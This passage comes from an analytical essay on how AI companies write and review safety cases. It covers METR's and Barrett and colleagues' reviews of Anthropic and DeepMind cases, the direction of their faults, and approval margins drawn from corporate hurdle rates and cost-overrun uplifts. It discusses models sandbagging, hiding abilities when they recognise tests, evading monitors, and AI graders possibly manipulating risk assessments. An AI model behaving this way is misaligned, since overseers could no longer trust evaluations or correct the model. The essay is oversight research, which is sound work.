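Barrett and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases. In one, they argue that behavioural tests can't show that a dangerous ability is absent, particularly if the model may be underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). In another, they argue that overseeing employees is a poor guide to overseeing AI, which works faster and can produce more than people can check. In the third, they object that DeepMind tested only its product, whereas industries such as aviation and medical devices also examine how the company develops and manages the product.

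The reviewers also criticized omissions in DeepMind's safety case. It covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also didn't specify what would make it invalid, although DeepMind was probably increasing its models' situational awareness, which is useful in a product. DeepMind listed several defeaters itself, which is more than most companies do, but it didn't estimate how serious they were or explain why it could accept them.

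Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of what a deployment decision would require, though they did not conclude that the model was dangerous. They said that had they been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for more information. That standard may be too strict, because they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had meant it only as research, and some of the documents they found missing may exist inside the company. They also praised the case for being unusually explicit about its argument.

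### Automated research, May 2026

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* contains the most serious criticism of an Anthropic case. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic again relied on a survey of its own staff about what the model could do.

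One person left one of the questions unanswered, and Anthropic's summary counted this as a "no". A "no" meant that the model was not capable enough to worry about, so the mistake favoured Anthropic's conclusion.

The miscount probably made little difference by itself. If all 20 people in a survey say no, and they are a random sample of the staff, as many as 14% of all staff could still say yes (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If only 19 of them answered, the limit rises to 15%. The small number of answers matters much more. But employees who skip a question may be the ones who are unsure, and "everyone said no" is more reassuring than "everyone who answered said no".

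METR also said that the survey was poorly framed, that the answer options were too coarse, and that METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. It concluded that the results provided little evidence of the overall level of risk. It also noticed a gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate its research, but AI could greatly speed up that research, and so add to the danger, long before full automation.

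METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had accumulated since the launch of Opus 4.6. It had run its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported using the model to automate a key field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR agreed with the safety case's conclusion even though the case did not adequately support it. METR's agreement is evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but not that Anthropic's leaders had good grounds for thinking so when they accepted the case. Someone who checked only whether reviewers endorsed the conclusion would count this review as a success for the author.

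### The August 2026 report: two reviews

METR split its work on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, into two reviews with very different levels of access.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the risk that a model would act against its developers' wishes. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think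 that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A case that depends on limited ability gets weaker with every new model, even if the safeguards stay as good as they were.

One step in the August report illustrates why ruling out misalignment is hard. The report claims that severe misalignment which is unknown to Anthropic and affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. Two of them call such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose that someone starts at even odds, that "unlikely" evidence cuts the odds to a quarter, and that "somewhat unlikely" evidence halves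 them:

```
four independent lines of evidence:   1/4 * 1/4 * 1/2 * 1/2 = 1/64,  a chance of 1.5%
all four share one blind spot:        1/4,                           a chance of 20%
```

Evaluation awareness could be a blind spot, because if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, Anthropic would have misjudged earlier models as well as the current ones.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review was part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That study took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied the company's own figures on computing power,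 headcount and AI use.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Still, the warning only helps if the company notices it. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report, so it was both setting the threshold and judging whether its models had crossed it.

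The larger study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. AI had not fully automated Anthropic's research, so the acceleration looks like the partial speed-up that METR had accused the February report of overlooking.

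The evidence was hard to interpret even with this much access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of it had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's finding about the threshold, unlike the miscounted survey answer, is therefore a judgement that reasonable people could dispute. Outsiders are in a worse position to assess it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

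METR also published its review late, 16 weeks after the date the report applied to. If Anthropic was progressing at double its earlier pace, it would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in seven months.

### Which way the errors pointed

The table lists the main faults from the six reviews. A fault favoured approval if correcting it would weaken the case.

| Case | Fault | Favoured approval? |
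|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot (reviewed October 2025) | Counted susceptibility to trick prompts as a sign of low ability | Yes |
| | Overlooked costly set-ups that might make the model more reliable | Yes |
| | Underrated a model's possible reasons for hiding its abilities | Yes |
| | Relied too much on bad motives showing up in written reasoning | Yes |
| | Left unclear which evidence mattered most | Unclear |
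| Opus 4.6 sabotage (March 2026) | Relied on the new model's similarity to the previous one | Yes |
| | Did not analyse evaluation awareness in depth | Yes |
| | Used a small staff survey as the main limit on the model's abilities | Yes |
| | Left out heavy use by another AI developer as a change that would raise the risk | Yes |
| | Left out that a scan had failed on 4% of training tasks | Yes |
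| | Treated the score on a covert task as about the highest possible | Yes |
| | Reported that score as higher than it should have been | No |
| | Did not say how much misbehaviour would count as dangerous | Unclear |
| DeepMind's scheming case (April 2026) | Assumed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth | Yes |
| | Stretched results on test tasks to cover real use | Yes |
| | Did not rule out deliberate underperformance | Yes |
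| | Accepted known defeaters without estimating their size | Yes |
| | Left "severe harm" and "internal deployment" vague | Unclear |
| February automated research (May 2026) | Counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | Yes |
| | Read too much into the staff survey | Yes |
| | Overlooked a large speed-up short of full automation | Yes |
| August misalignment (October 2026) | Used methods too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence | Yes |
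| | Made monitoring look stronger in public than the withheld examples suggested | Yes |
| August automated research (November 2026) | May have missed that models had crossed an early-warning threshold | Yes |

Twenty faults favoured approval, one went against it, and three had no clear direction. The faults are not independent, because the two complaints about staff surveys are closely related and may concern the same survey. Another reader could also divide the faults differently and get a different total. It therefore isn't appropriate to calculate the odds of this split by assuming that each of the 21 faults with a clear direction was equally likely to go either way. That calculation would put the chance of at least 20 of them favouring approval at about 1 in 95,000.

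The count is also weak evidence of bias, because almost any gap in an argument for safety makes the system look safer than the evidence justifies. Mistakes that could easily have gone either way are more informative, but there are only a few of them. The clearest are the missing survey answer, which favoured approval, and the inflated test score, which counted against it. An unbiased but slightly careless author might make one of each. Anthropic also had a reason to point out the inflated score, because the correction made its model look safer.

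### Advocacy, immature science or one-sided reviewers?

Reviewers who look only for overstatement would find mostly overstatement, even in the work of unbiased authors. Barrett and colleagues say they set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. METR doesn't describe its work that way, but it grades each issue by how much it threatens the conclusion. When the conclusion is that a risk is very low, being too cautious about one of the steps can't threaten it. METR therefore has little reason to search for such errors, though it did record one, the inflated score.

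The effect of one-sided searching can be large:

```
share of reported faults that favour approval = p*a / (p*a + (1-p)*b)

p = share of all faults that favour approval
a = chance that reviewers report a fault that favours approval
b = chance that reviewers report a fault that goes against it
```

Suppose reviewers report 80% of the faults that favour approval and 10% of the others. If unbiased authors make equal numbers of both kinds, 89% of the reported faults will favour approval. If biased authors make four faults that favour approval for each one that doesn't, the share will be 97%. Of the 21 faults actually reported, 20 (95%) favour approval. That result is only about 1.6 times as likely with the biased authors as with the unbiased ones. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 61% sure that the authors were biased.

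The science is also immature. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls the study of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says it has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A company can report good results on tests of its model's behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on the tests. Barrett and colleagues likewise attribute the gaps in DeepMind's case to the state of the field rather than to any particular failing of the company. This explanation is consistent with the reviews of both companies, which raised much the same doubt about whether tests can reveal what a model is hiding.

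Immature science explains weak evidence better than it explains confident conclusions. An unbiased author with poor tests could write that nobody knows how large the risk is. When authors repeatedly conclude from weak evidence that a risk is "very low" or "very unlikely", advocacy bias becomes more plausible, most likely the kind in which authors believe what they argue. They may have had other good reasons for confidence, though. METR agreed with their conclusion each time, often because the models weren't very capable.

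Some of Anthropic's behaviour is hard to reconcile with advocacy. It told METR about the failed scan and changed its pilot report in response to criticism. The August report lists four limitations, each a reason the risk might be higher than Anthropic believed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the report at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*, whose contents list includes Anthropic's accounts of training on misaligned behaviour by mistake and of agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. An author who cared only about approval would have left most of this out. But people can disclose a weakness and still give it too little weight, and Anthropic still wrote "very unlikely" in the August report despite the limitations it listed.

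Haste may explain some of the rest. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that companies increasingly make safety decisions under time pressure, and that documents written by AI can look coherent even if nobody properly understands them. Haste could easily explain a miscounted answer in a small survey. But bias may still play a part, because authors in a hurry probably check unwelcome numbers more carefully than welcome ones.

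The most likely explanation is that immature science causes most of the weaknesses, and that the reviewers' methods make those weaknesses look more one-sided than they are. Advocacy bias probably contributes to the safety case writers' confidence, but we can't tell from these reviews how much.

### What six reviews can support

Six reviews of two companies are enough to show that faults remain in the safety cases companies give to reviewers. Anthropic had already reviewed drafts of at least two of its reports internally, and METR still found significant problems with them. Outside criticism can also improve a case, as it did with the pilot.

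We can't tell from these reviews how often safety cases reach the wrong conclusion. METR accepted the conclusions of all five cases it reviewed, but even if those five were a random sample, the share of all safety cases whose conclusions it would reject could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. METR also wrote all five reviews, so anything it tends to miss would affect all of them.

METR's reviews are a weak test of whether bias affects a safety case's conclusion. METR thought the risk was low each time, partly because the models were not yet capable of much more serious harm, so biased and unbiased authors would have reached the same conclusion. Bias would matter far more for a model whose risk was close to the limit, and METR has not yet published a review in which it judged an Anthropic model to be that close.

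The six cases are probably better on average than those no outsider has read. Anthropic agreed to METR's reviews, and DeepMind chose to publish its case. A company that knew its case was weak would be less likely to do either.

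## Does a stricter approval threshold correct for optimistic authors?

An approver who expects optimistic safety cases can set a stricter threshold instead of trying to make the authors less optimistic. If safety cases tend to estimate the risk at half its true level, for example, the approver could accept only cases that claim at most half the acceptable risk. Companies have done something similar for decades by setting hurdle rates above their cost of capital. A stricter threshold can correct a bias that is sincere and roughly constant. It does little against authors who know about the margin and can exaggerate without consequence, and it then mainly hurts the honest ones.

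### How far hurdle rates exceed the cost of capital

*A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995), by James Poterba and Lawrence Summers, reports on an autumn 1990 survey of chief executives at Fortune magazine's 1,000 largest American companies. The average hurdle rate was 12.2% after inflation, well above shareholders' average return over the previous half-century.

Meier and Tarhan later measured the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital more directly in *Corporate Investment Decision Practices And the Hurdle Rate Premium Puzzle*. They surveyed 4,600 American finance chiefs in 2003, received 127 replies, and calculated the cost of capital for the firms with enough market data. They chose assumptions that would make their estimates high, but hurdle rates were still about five percentage points higher than those estimates.

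Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why do firms use high discount rates?*, put the average hurdle rate at twice the cost of capital. This isn't independent confirmation, because Meier and Tarhan are among the co-authors and the sample is apparently the same 127 firms. But Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, also found a gap of about six percentage points between hurdle rates and the cost of capital, which had lasted at least two decades. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, used figures that managers gave investors on conference calls, where analysts can compare them with later results.

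| Source of the figures | Average hurdle rate | Cost of capital | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US finance chiefs, 2003 | 14.1% | About 9% | About 5 |
| Apparently the same survey, analysed in 2016 | 15.1% | About half the hurdle rate | About 7.5 |
| US finance chiefs, 2019 | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Managers on conference calls, 2002–2021 | 15.7% | 8.4% | 7.3 |
| The same calls, only firms that charge projects for all overheads | 11.5% | 8.4% (all firms) | 3.1 |

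Many firms leave some headquarters overheads out of a project's cash flows and raise the hurdle rate to cover them. This practice seems to explain more than half of the gap on the conference calls. Gormsen and Huber say optimistic forecasts could still contribute but are not needed to explain why hurdle rates are so high.

### Other reasons for the premium

Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues found that firms with high hurdle rates tended to have plenty of cash and little debt. They argue that these firms lack qualified managers and staff, and turn down profitable projects to stay free for better ones. Mante (2017), in a summary also titled *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, notes that firms that were short of money used rates closer to their cost of capital.

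Waiting can also be valuable. Suppose a factory costs $10 million and will be worth either $15 million or $6 million, with equal probability. Building it now gains $0.5 million on average. If the firm can wait a year to learn the factory's value, it will build only in the good case and gain $2.5 million on average, or about $2.3 million when discounted at 10%. A high hurdle rate makes the firm wait. *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* (Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, 2011) found that measures of the benefit of waiting explained 35% of the variation in hurdle rates between firms. Market risk, which is supposed to determine the cost of capital, explained only 10%. However, the firms that gain most from waiting may also have the hardest projects to forecast, so some of the 35% could reflect caution about forecasts.

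A hurdle rate can also be a bargaining tool. Barry, Carlin and colleagues report in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* that nearly 80% of finance chiefs use a raised hurdle rate. As Rice Business' *How Do Firms Actually Use Hurdle Rates?* explains, a manager can tell a supplier or landowner that the project will not go ahead unless the price falls. Raising the rate for this purpose would be worthwhile even if every forecast were accurate.

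Most of the finance chiefs in the 2003 survey may not have thought they were adding a premium, since 72% said their hurdle rate was their cost of capital. Habit also contributes to the gap between the two rates. Gormsen and Huber estimate that this gap grew by about 2.5 percentage points at American firms between 2002 and 2021, largely because firms were slow to lower their hurdle rates as capital became cheaper. One finance chief told Graham that his firm had kept its rate at 17% for decades.

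Some of the premium does seem to be a response to doubtful forecasts. Finance chiefs told Graham's survey team that one reason for it was to leave a margin for error in the analysis. About half of the European finance chiefs described earlier said a raised hurdle rate was important for getting truthful forecasts. But nobody has measured how large this part of the premium is, so an AI company can't treat the five or six points as businesses' estimate of how much their managers exaggerate.

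It is also unclear how well the premium works. Gormsen and Huber found 211 cases in which a firm mentioned both its hurdle rate and the return on a finished project. A hurdle rate one point higher went with a return 1.26 points higher. This may be because high hurdle rates keep out weak projects, but firms with better opportunities can also set higher rates, and managers choose which returns to mention. A larger gap also has a drawback, since each extra point went with an investment rate 0.8 points lower over the following year.

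### When rejecting good projects is the best policy

Headquarters may sensibly reject projects that it knows could be worthwhile. Rick Antle and Gary Eppen showed why in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (1985). In a simple version of their model, a project brings in $1 million. It costs between zero and $1 million, with every value equally likely, and only the manager knows the cost. The manager benefits from any money left over, which economists call slack, for instance by hiring extra staff or moving to better offices.

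If headquarters paid whatever the manager asked for, the manager would always ask for $1 million and headquarters would gain nothing. Suppose it instead offers a fixed budget of b million dollars. The manager can do the project only if the true cost is b or less, which has a probability of b, and headquarters then gains 1 − b:

```
expected gain = b * (1 - b)

b = 0.3:   0.21
b = 0.5:   0.25   (the maximum)
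b = 0.7:   0.21
```

Headquarters does best with a cap of $0.5 million. Every project that costs less than $1 million is worth doing, so this policy rejects half of the worthwhile projects. If headquarters knew the true cost, it would gain $0.5 million on average. With the cap it gains $0.25 million, and the other $0.25 million is split equally between the manager's slack and the lost value of the rejected projects. The cap means headquarters requires a 100% return, even though capital costs nothing in this example.

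Offering more money to managers who report higher costs would not help, because managers with cheap projects would report high costs too. The best policy therefore gives every project the same budget (Baiman, Heinle and Saouma, *Multi-stage Capital Budgeting with Delayed Consumption of Slack*). When the owner can choose only one of several projects, the owner can set a cost target for each. *Selection from Many Investments with Managerial Private Information* (Antle, Bogetoft and Stark, 1999) shows that the owner should pick the project whose reported cost is lowest relative to its target, and fund it as if it cost exactly the target.

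Headquarters also has to keep its word. If a manager proves that a project needs $0.7 million, headquarters could gain $0.3 million by giving in, but then other managers would ask for $0.7 million as well. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment and the Disciplinary Role of Voluntary Capital Rationing* (1997) similarly argues that high hurdle rates need some mechanism to stop the firm from investing more afterwards. The leaders of an AI company would face a similar temptation to give in if a safety case narrowly missed the approval threshold while a competitor was about to launch.

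The cap works because a manager who needs $0.7 million can't complete the project with $0.5 million. But an author who halves the claimed risk in a safety case still gets to launch the model, with the true risk unchanged. A limit on something the approver can measure would be closer to the cap. For example, the approver could plant harmful answers in the model's traffic and allow the launch only if the monitor misses at most 1 in 100. A team whose monitor misses 3 in 100 would gain nothing by claiming a better figure.

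### How authors can undo a known margin

Suppose the acceptable risk is 10 in 10,000 per year, and the approver requires 5 in 10,000 to allow for optimism. An honest author reports the true risk, but an author willing to exaggerate the system's safety can report whatever figure will pass, without penalty.

| Author | True risk per 10,000 | Claim with no margin | Claim when the bar is 5 | Result with the margin |
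|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 8 | 8 | Rejected, although acceptable |
| Inflator | 20 | 10 | 5 | Accepted, although too risky |

The approver could lower the bar to 2, but the inflator would then write 2.

A margin can even make the accepted cases worse on average. Suppose true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 20 in 10,000, and half of the authors are inflators. Without a margin, all of the inflators and half of the honest authors pass, and a third of the accepted cases are too risky. With the margin, all of the inflators still pass but only a quarter of the honest authors do, so 40% of the accepted cases are too risky.

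Honest authors who keep losing may also start to exaggerate, or slip into motivated reasoning and talk themselves into a lower estimate.

But people can also respond to a strict threshold by doing better work. Barry and colleagues found signs in firms' realised returns that managers aim to beat the hurdle rate. Because these are actual returns, not forecasts, some managers may have cut costs or bargained harder to reach it. A team facing a stricter safety threshold might likewise improve its monitor, especially if that is easier than making the claim look better.

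Better checking lets the approver use a smaller margin, which rejects fewer honest authors. Suppose approval is worth 4 points to an author, who loses 1 point through extra work or danger to their reputation for each 1 in 10,000 by which they understate the true risk. The author will understate it by at most 4 in 10,000. The approver can then set the limit at 6 in 10,000, so that an author who understates the risk can just pass with a true risk of 10 in 10,000 but not with 11. An honest author with a true risk of 8 in 10,000 would still fail. If better checks doubled the loss from understating the risk, authors would understate it by at most 2 in 10,000, and the approver could raise the limit to 8 in 10,000, which would let the honest author pass.

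A stricter threshold also works if all authors have the same sincere bias and don't change their estimates in response to the threshold. If they all report half of the true risk, a threshold of 5 accepts exactly the cases with a true risk of 10 or less. But authors presumably differ in their bias, and the same threshold could then accept a true risk of 20 from someone who understates risk by a factor of four and reject a true risk of 8 from someone unbiased.

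An approver could keep the margin secret, but authors would learn something about it from each decision. Secrecy would also conflict with publishing the rules in advance, which helps outsiders notice if a company relaxes them.

### Corrections drawn from past projects

Approvers can base a correction on what happened to similar projects. This method, called reference class forecasting, grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy, and Flyvbjerg developed it for large construction projects. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind and compares each one's final cost with its estimate. The approver then decides what chance of an overrun is acceptable and raises the new estimate by the percentage that would have kept overruns among the past projects to that rate.

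In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated for Britain's Department for Transport how much to add to project cost estimates. Adding 40% would have covered the final cost of half of the past rail projects they studied, and adding 57% would have covered 80% of them. For roads, the figures were 15% and 32%.

The UK Treasury introduced "optimism bias" uplifts in 2003, based on the engineering firm Mott MacDonald's review of 50 large public projects. Appraisers start with the upper uplift for a project and move towards the lower one as they show they have dealt with the causes of past overruns.

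| Type of project | Upper uplift on capital cost | Lower uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% |

The uplifts are largest for equipment and development, the category that seems closest to a new AI model. The correction is weakest when the uplift is reduced from its upper figure, because the promoter supplies much of the evidence that the causes of overruns are under control. A promoter who exaggerates that evidence can cancel most of the correction.

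One clear advantage of an uplift over a hurdle premium is that it changes the number thought to be biased. Raising the hurdle rate from 10% to 14% reduces the present value of next year's cash by 3.5% and that of cash in 20 years by about half. That would be the right correction only if forecasts for distant years were that much more inflated than those for next year.

There is some evidence that reference classes improve accuracy. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared several forecasting methods on real projects and found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration best. The method used records of comparable projects, so the result provides little evidence about projects with few precedents.

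An unusual project can far exceed even a generous allowance for overruns. In 2013 the British government budgeted £42.6 billion for the whole of High Speed 2, a new railway, and a third of that was contingency. In early 2024 the company building it estimated that the first section alone would cost between £49 billion and £57 billion. Inflation and design changes explain part of the increase, and one railway isn't enough evidence that uplifts fail in general.

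Fewer overruns wouldn't prove that forecasts had become more accurate. If a government adds 57% to every cost estimate, more projects will finish within budget even if the original estimates are as poor as before. Managers who know about the extra money may also spend it. And if two rail projects get the same percentage increase, the approver still can't tell which estimate was more optimistic, so the increase doesn't help them choose between the projects.

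### Margins in AI companies' frameworks

AI companies use early warnings as a kind of safety margin. Google DeepMind runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical capability level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert for help with cyberattacks, although the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level.

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic put a number on such a margin. It aimed to set its warning thresholds so that a model that reached one would still need about six times as much effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, to become dangerous. The company planned to repeat the tests whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, training could continue while staff ran them. The company included the buffer to allow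 for the model's growth and didn't base it on an estimate of its testers' optimism. If the testers missed some of what the model could do, part of the buffer would already be gone.

Companies also tighten the standard of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections against helping people build weapons, but it added them because it could no longer rule out the need. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra's cyber capabilities, as described earlier. This standard seems better than a fixed margin in one respect, because it becomes stricter as the evidence gets weaker. If an author skips an important test, a danger becomes harder to rule out.

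But someone still has to decide what counts as ruling a danger out. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models had saturated the company's best task-based tests for automated research, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much further they could go. Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low", though with less conviction. An early warning also provides little margin if the company can revise the threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic had revised the threshold that METR thought its models might have crossed.

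A margin is hard to apply to ratings in words, because an approver can't demand half of "low". Between February and August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported. Nobody outside the company can say whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold, or how far "low" is from unacceptable. The companies define most of their thresholds by what a model can do, which at least allows a margin that people can test. For example, an approver could require stronger safeguards once a model completes half of a dangerous task, rather than all of it.

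### Setting the size of a margin without a record

Engineers in some industries can test their margins directly, but no AI company can test a claim about catastrophe this way. American rules generally require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a test 777 upwards until they broke, at 1.54 times that load.

Rasmusen shows what the size should depend on when estimates are honest but imprecise. His formula, a consequence of the selection effect, makes the margin larger when measurements are noisier and when the typical proposal is worse than what the company already has. In his example, the current policy is worth 100, new ones are worth 90 on average, and their true values have a standard deviation of 15:

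| Standard deviation of the measurement error | Score a new policy needs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 101 |
| 10 | 104 |
| 15 | 110 |
| 40 | 171 |

Using the same margin for every safety case would therefore be a mistake. A claim about a thoroughly tested monitor may need only a small margin, while a claim about a model's hidden goals may need one so large that no case could pass.

AI companies don't have Rasmusen's inputs for catastrophes, but they could build a record for smaller claims. Suppose a company goes back to nine safeguards and compares the miss rate in each safety case with the rate in actual use. In the worst case, the true rate was three times the claimed one. If the tenth claim is of the same kind as the first nine, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that it will turn out to be the worst of them all:

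```
chance that the next error exceeds all n earlier ones = 1 / (n + 1)
```

The company could triple the tenth claim and be 90% confident that the result is high enough. Nine comparisons are feasible, but new models and new methods of attack would make the tenth case less like the others. The company would also need to find the harmful answers that its monitor missed, probably by having people check a random sample.

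When toxicology regulators have little data on people, they commonly take the highest dose that did no observable harm to animals and divide it by 100. A factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. These factors are partly convention, but each covers a specific gap in the evidence, and regulators can change it when they get better data. A safety case could include one factor for the difference between tests and real use, and another for attackers who are more skilled than the testers. Authors would still have an incentive to argue that the gaps had closed, so someone else should set the factors.

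The fact that a disaster is much worse than a delay is a weaker argument for a margin than it first seems. In the earlier example, a release was worth $1 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, which made the acceptable risk 1 in 1,000. That limit already accounts for the difference, so adding a margin because of it would count it twice.

Uncertainty about the estimate does justify a margin, even if the author is unbiased. Suppose a safety case claims a risk of 1 in 2,000, but the true risk is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000 is about 1 in 400, which is well over the limit. The expected loss depends on this average, so the release isn't worthwhile. For an estimate that is equally likely to be too low or too high by a factor of k:

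```
average risk = claimed risk * (k + 1/k) / 2

k = 2:    1.25 times the claim
k = 3:    1.67 times the claim
k = 10:   5.05 times the claim
```

With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and tenfold uncertainty, the approver should accept only claims below about 1 in 5,000. Better tests that reduced the uncertainty to a factor of two would make the margin much smaller, which gives the company a reason to pay for them.

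The approver shouldn't rely on the author's estimate of k, because forecasters tend to be overconfident. Graham asked finance chiefs for ranges that should have contained the return on the American stock market 80% of the time, but they contained it 26% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have had to be almost four times as wide to reach 80%. Graham also describes a banker whose energy-company clients refused to plan for oil below $80 a barrel when the price was $100. After weeks of argument, the banker persuaded them to consider $70, and the price soon fell well below that. Graham suggests that high hurdle rates may partly make up for such overconfidence. However, ranges that are too narrow are a different problem from forecasts that are too high on average.

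This calculation only works if the claimed 1 in 2,000 is an honest central estimate. If the approver multiplies every claimed risk by five and exaggeration carries no penalty, a team willing to exaggerate will divide its next estimate by five. A margin for uncertainty therefore still depends on evidence that the author can't adjust to meet the threshold.

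## What can a company change in who writes the case and how they are rewarded?

A stricter threshold doesn't make a safety case's author less eager for approval. A company can instead have someone else write the case, change how the author is paid, set the tests in advance, appoint someone to argue against the case, or check the author's predictions afterwards.

### Builders or a separate team?

The main argument for letting builders write their own safety cases, which older industries accepted, is that they know the system best and so should be responsible for showing that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues add that some of this knowledge is hard to put into words, so rules on sharing information wouldn't capture it. They were writing about companies and regulators, but the point applies equally to teams inside a company. The engineer who built model M's monitor is the person most likely to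 know that some traffic bypasses it.

Writing the case may also make the builders more careful. An engineer who has to explain why the monitor is good enough might notice a gap and close it. If another team does the explaining, the engineer may come to see safety as that team's job. Barrett and colleagues add that a good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system.

People defend their own choices. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students playing executives split $20 million of research money between two divisions, one of which had received an earlier grant and then done badly. Students who had chosen that division for the earlier grant gave it about $13 million, while those who read that a predecessor had chosen it gave it about $9 million. Staw and two colleagues later followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks reported more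 bad loans after senior managers had left. The new managers may have had their own motive for reporting losses early, since those losses look like a predecessor's fault.

Buhl and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which a designated team writes the safety case, a separate internal team reviews it, and leadership decides. The writers then have no safeguards of their own to defend, but they know less about the safeguards than the engineers do. Suppose M's safeguards have ten weaknesses. The engineers know of eight but would report only four. A separate writing team finds only five but reports them all, so the approver learns of one more. That team would find fewer if the engineers stopped answering its questions. It also has a stake in acceptance, because accepted safety cases are its most visible product.

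Rotating authors could preserve more of the builders' knowledge. Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied a bank in Argentina that routinely moved its loan officers to new borrowers after about three years. As a move approached, officers' reports on their borrowers became more accurate and contained more bad news. Admitting a problem did less damage to an officer's career than having a successor expose it. The study is some of the best evidence for any internal remedy, because it comes from employees whose careers were at stake, although only about one in eight European finance chiefs considered rotation important for truthful forecasts. An AI company releases models every few months, so it could tell each author that someone else will write the next case and review the old one.

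The company could also have the engineers write and sign the factual statements about their own safeguards, such as which traffic the monitor reads, and have a separate author decide what those facts prove. This seems better than giving either side the whole job, because engineers find it harder to slant a plain statement of fact than a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable.

AI models now do some of this work too. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each of the company's training environments for incentives to seek power, and none scored above 18 out of 100. Claude models also graded many of the tests of Opus 4.6. Staff spent tens of hours checking transcripts by hand in the most important settings and found few serious grading mistakes, but they read only a handful of transcripts from one of the sabotage tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy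 calls for very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, because those systems might manipulate it.

People may not properly understand a case that AI wrote, so Barrett and colleagues propose that the person making the decision write a short case about their own understanding. It would give evidence that they can explain the argument, predict how the system will behave and revise their view. It would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers worked through the idea for a fictional robotics company and designed tests, but nobody has taken them yet.

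### Pay

In an ordinary company, paying divisional managers according to the whole firm's results gives them a reason not to exaggerate, because a manager who wins money for a poor factory takes it from a better project and shares in the loss. But accepting one safety case rarely takes anything away from another project, and an author who owns shares mostly gains from a launch.

The fear of losing those shares in a disaster is too weak a counterweight. Take the earlier release that is worth $1 billion and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose that the company is worth $100 billion and would lose all of it:

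```
break-even chance of disaster = gain from release / loss in a disaster

for the world:          1 / 1,000
for the shareholders:   1 / 100
```

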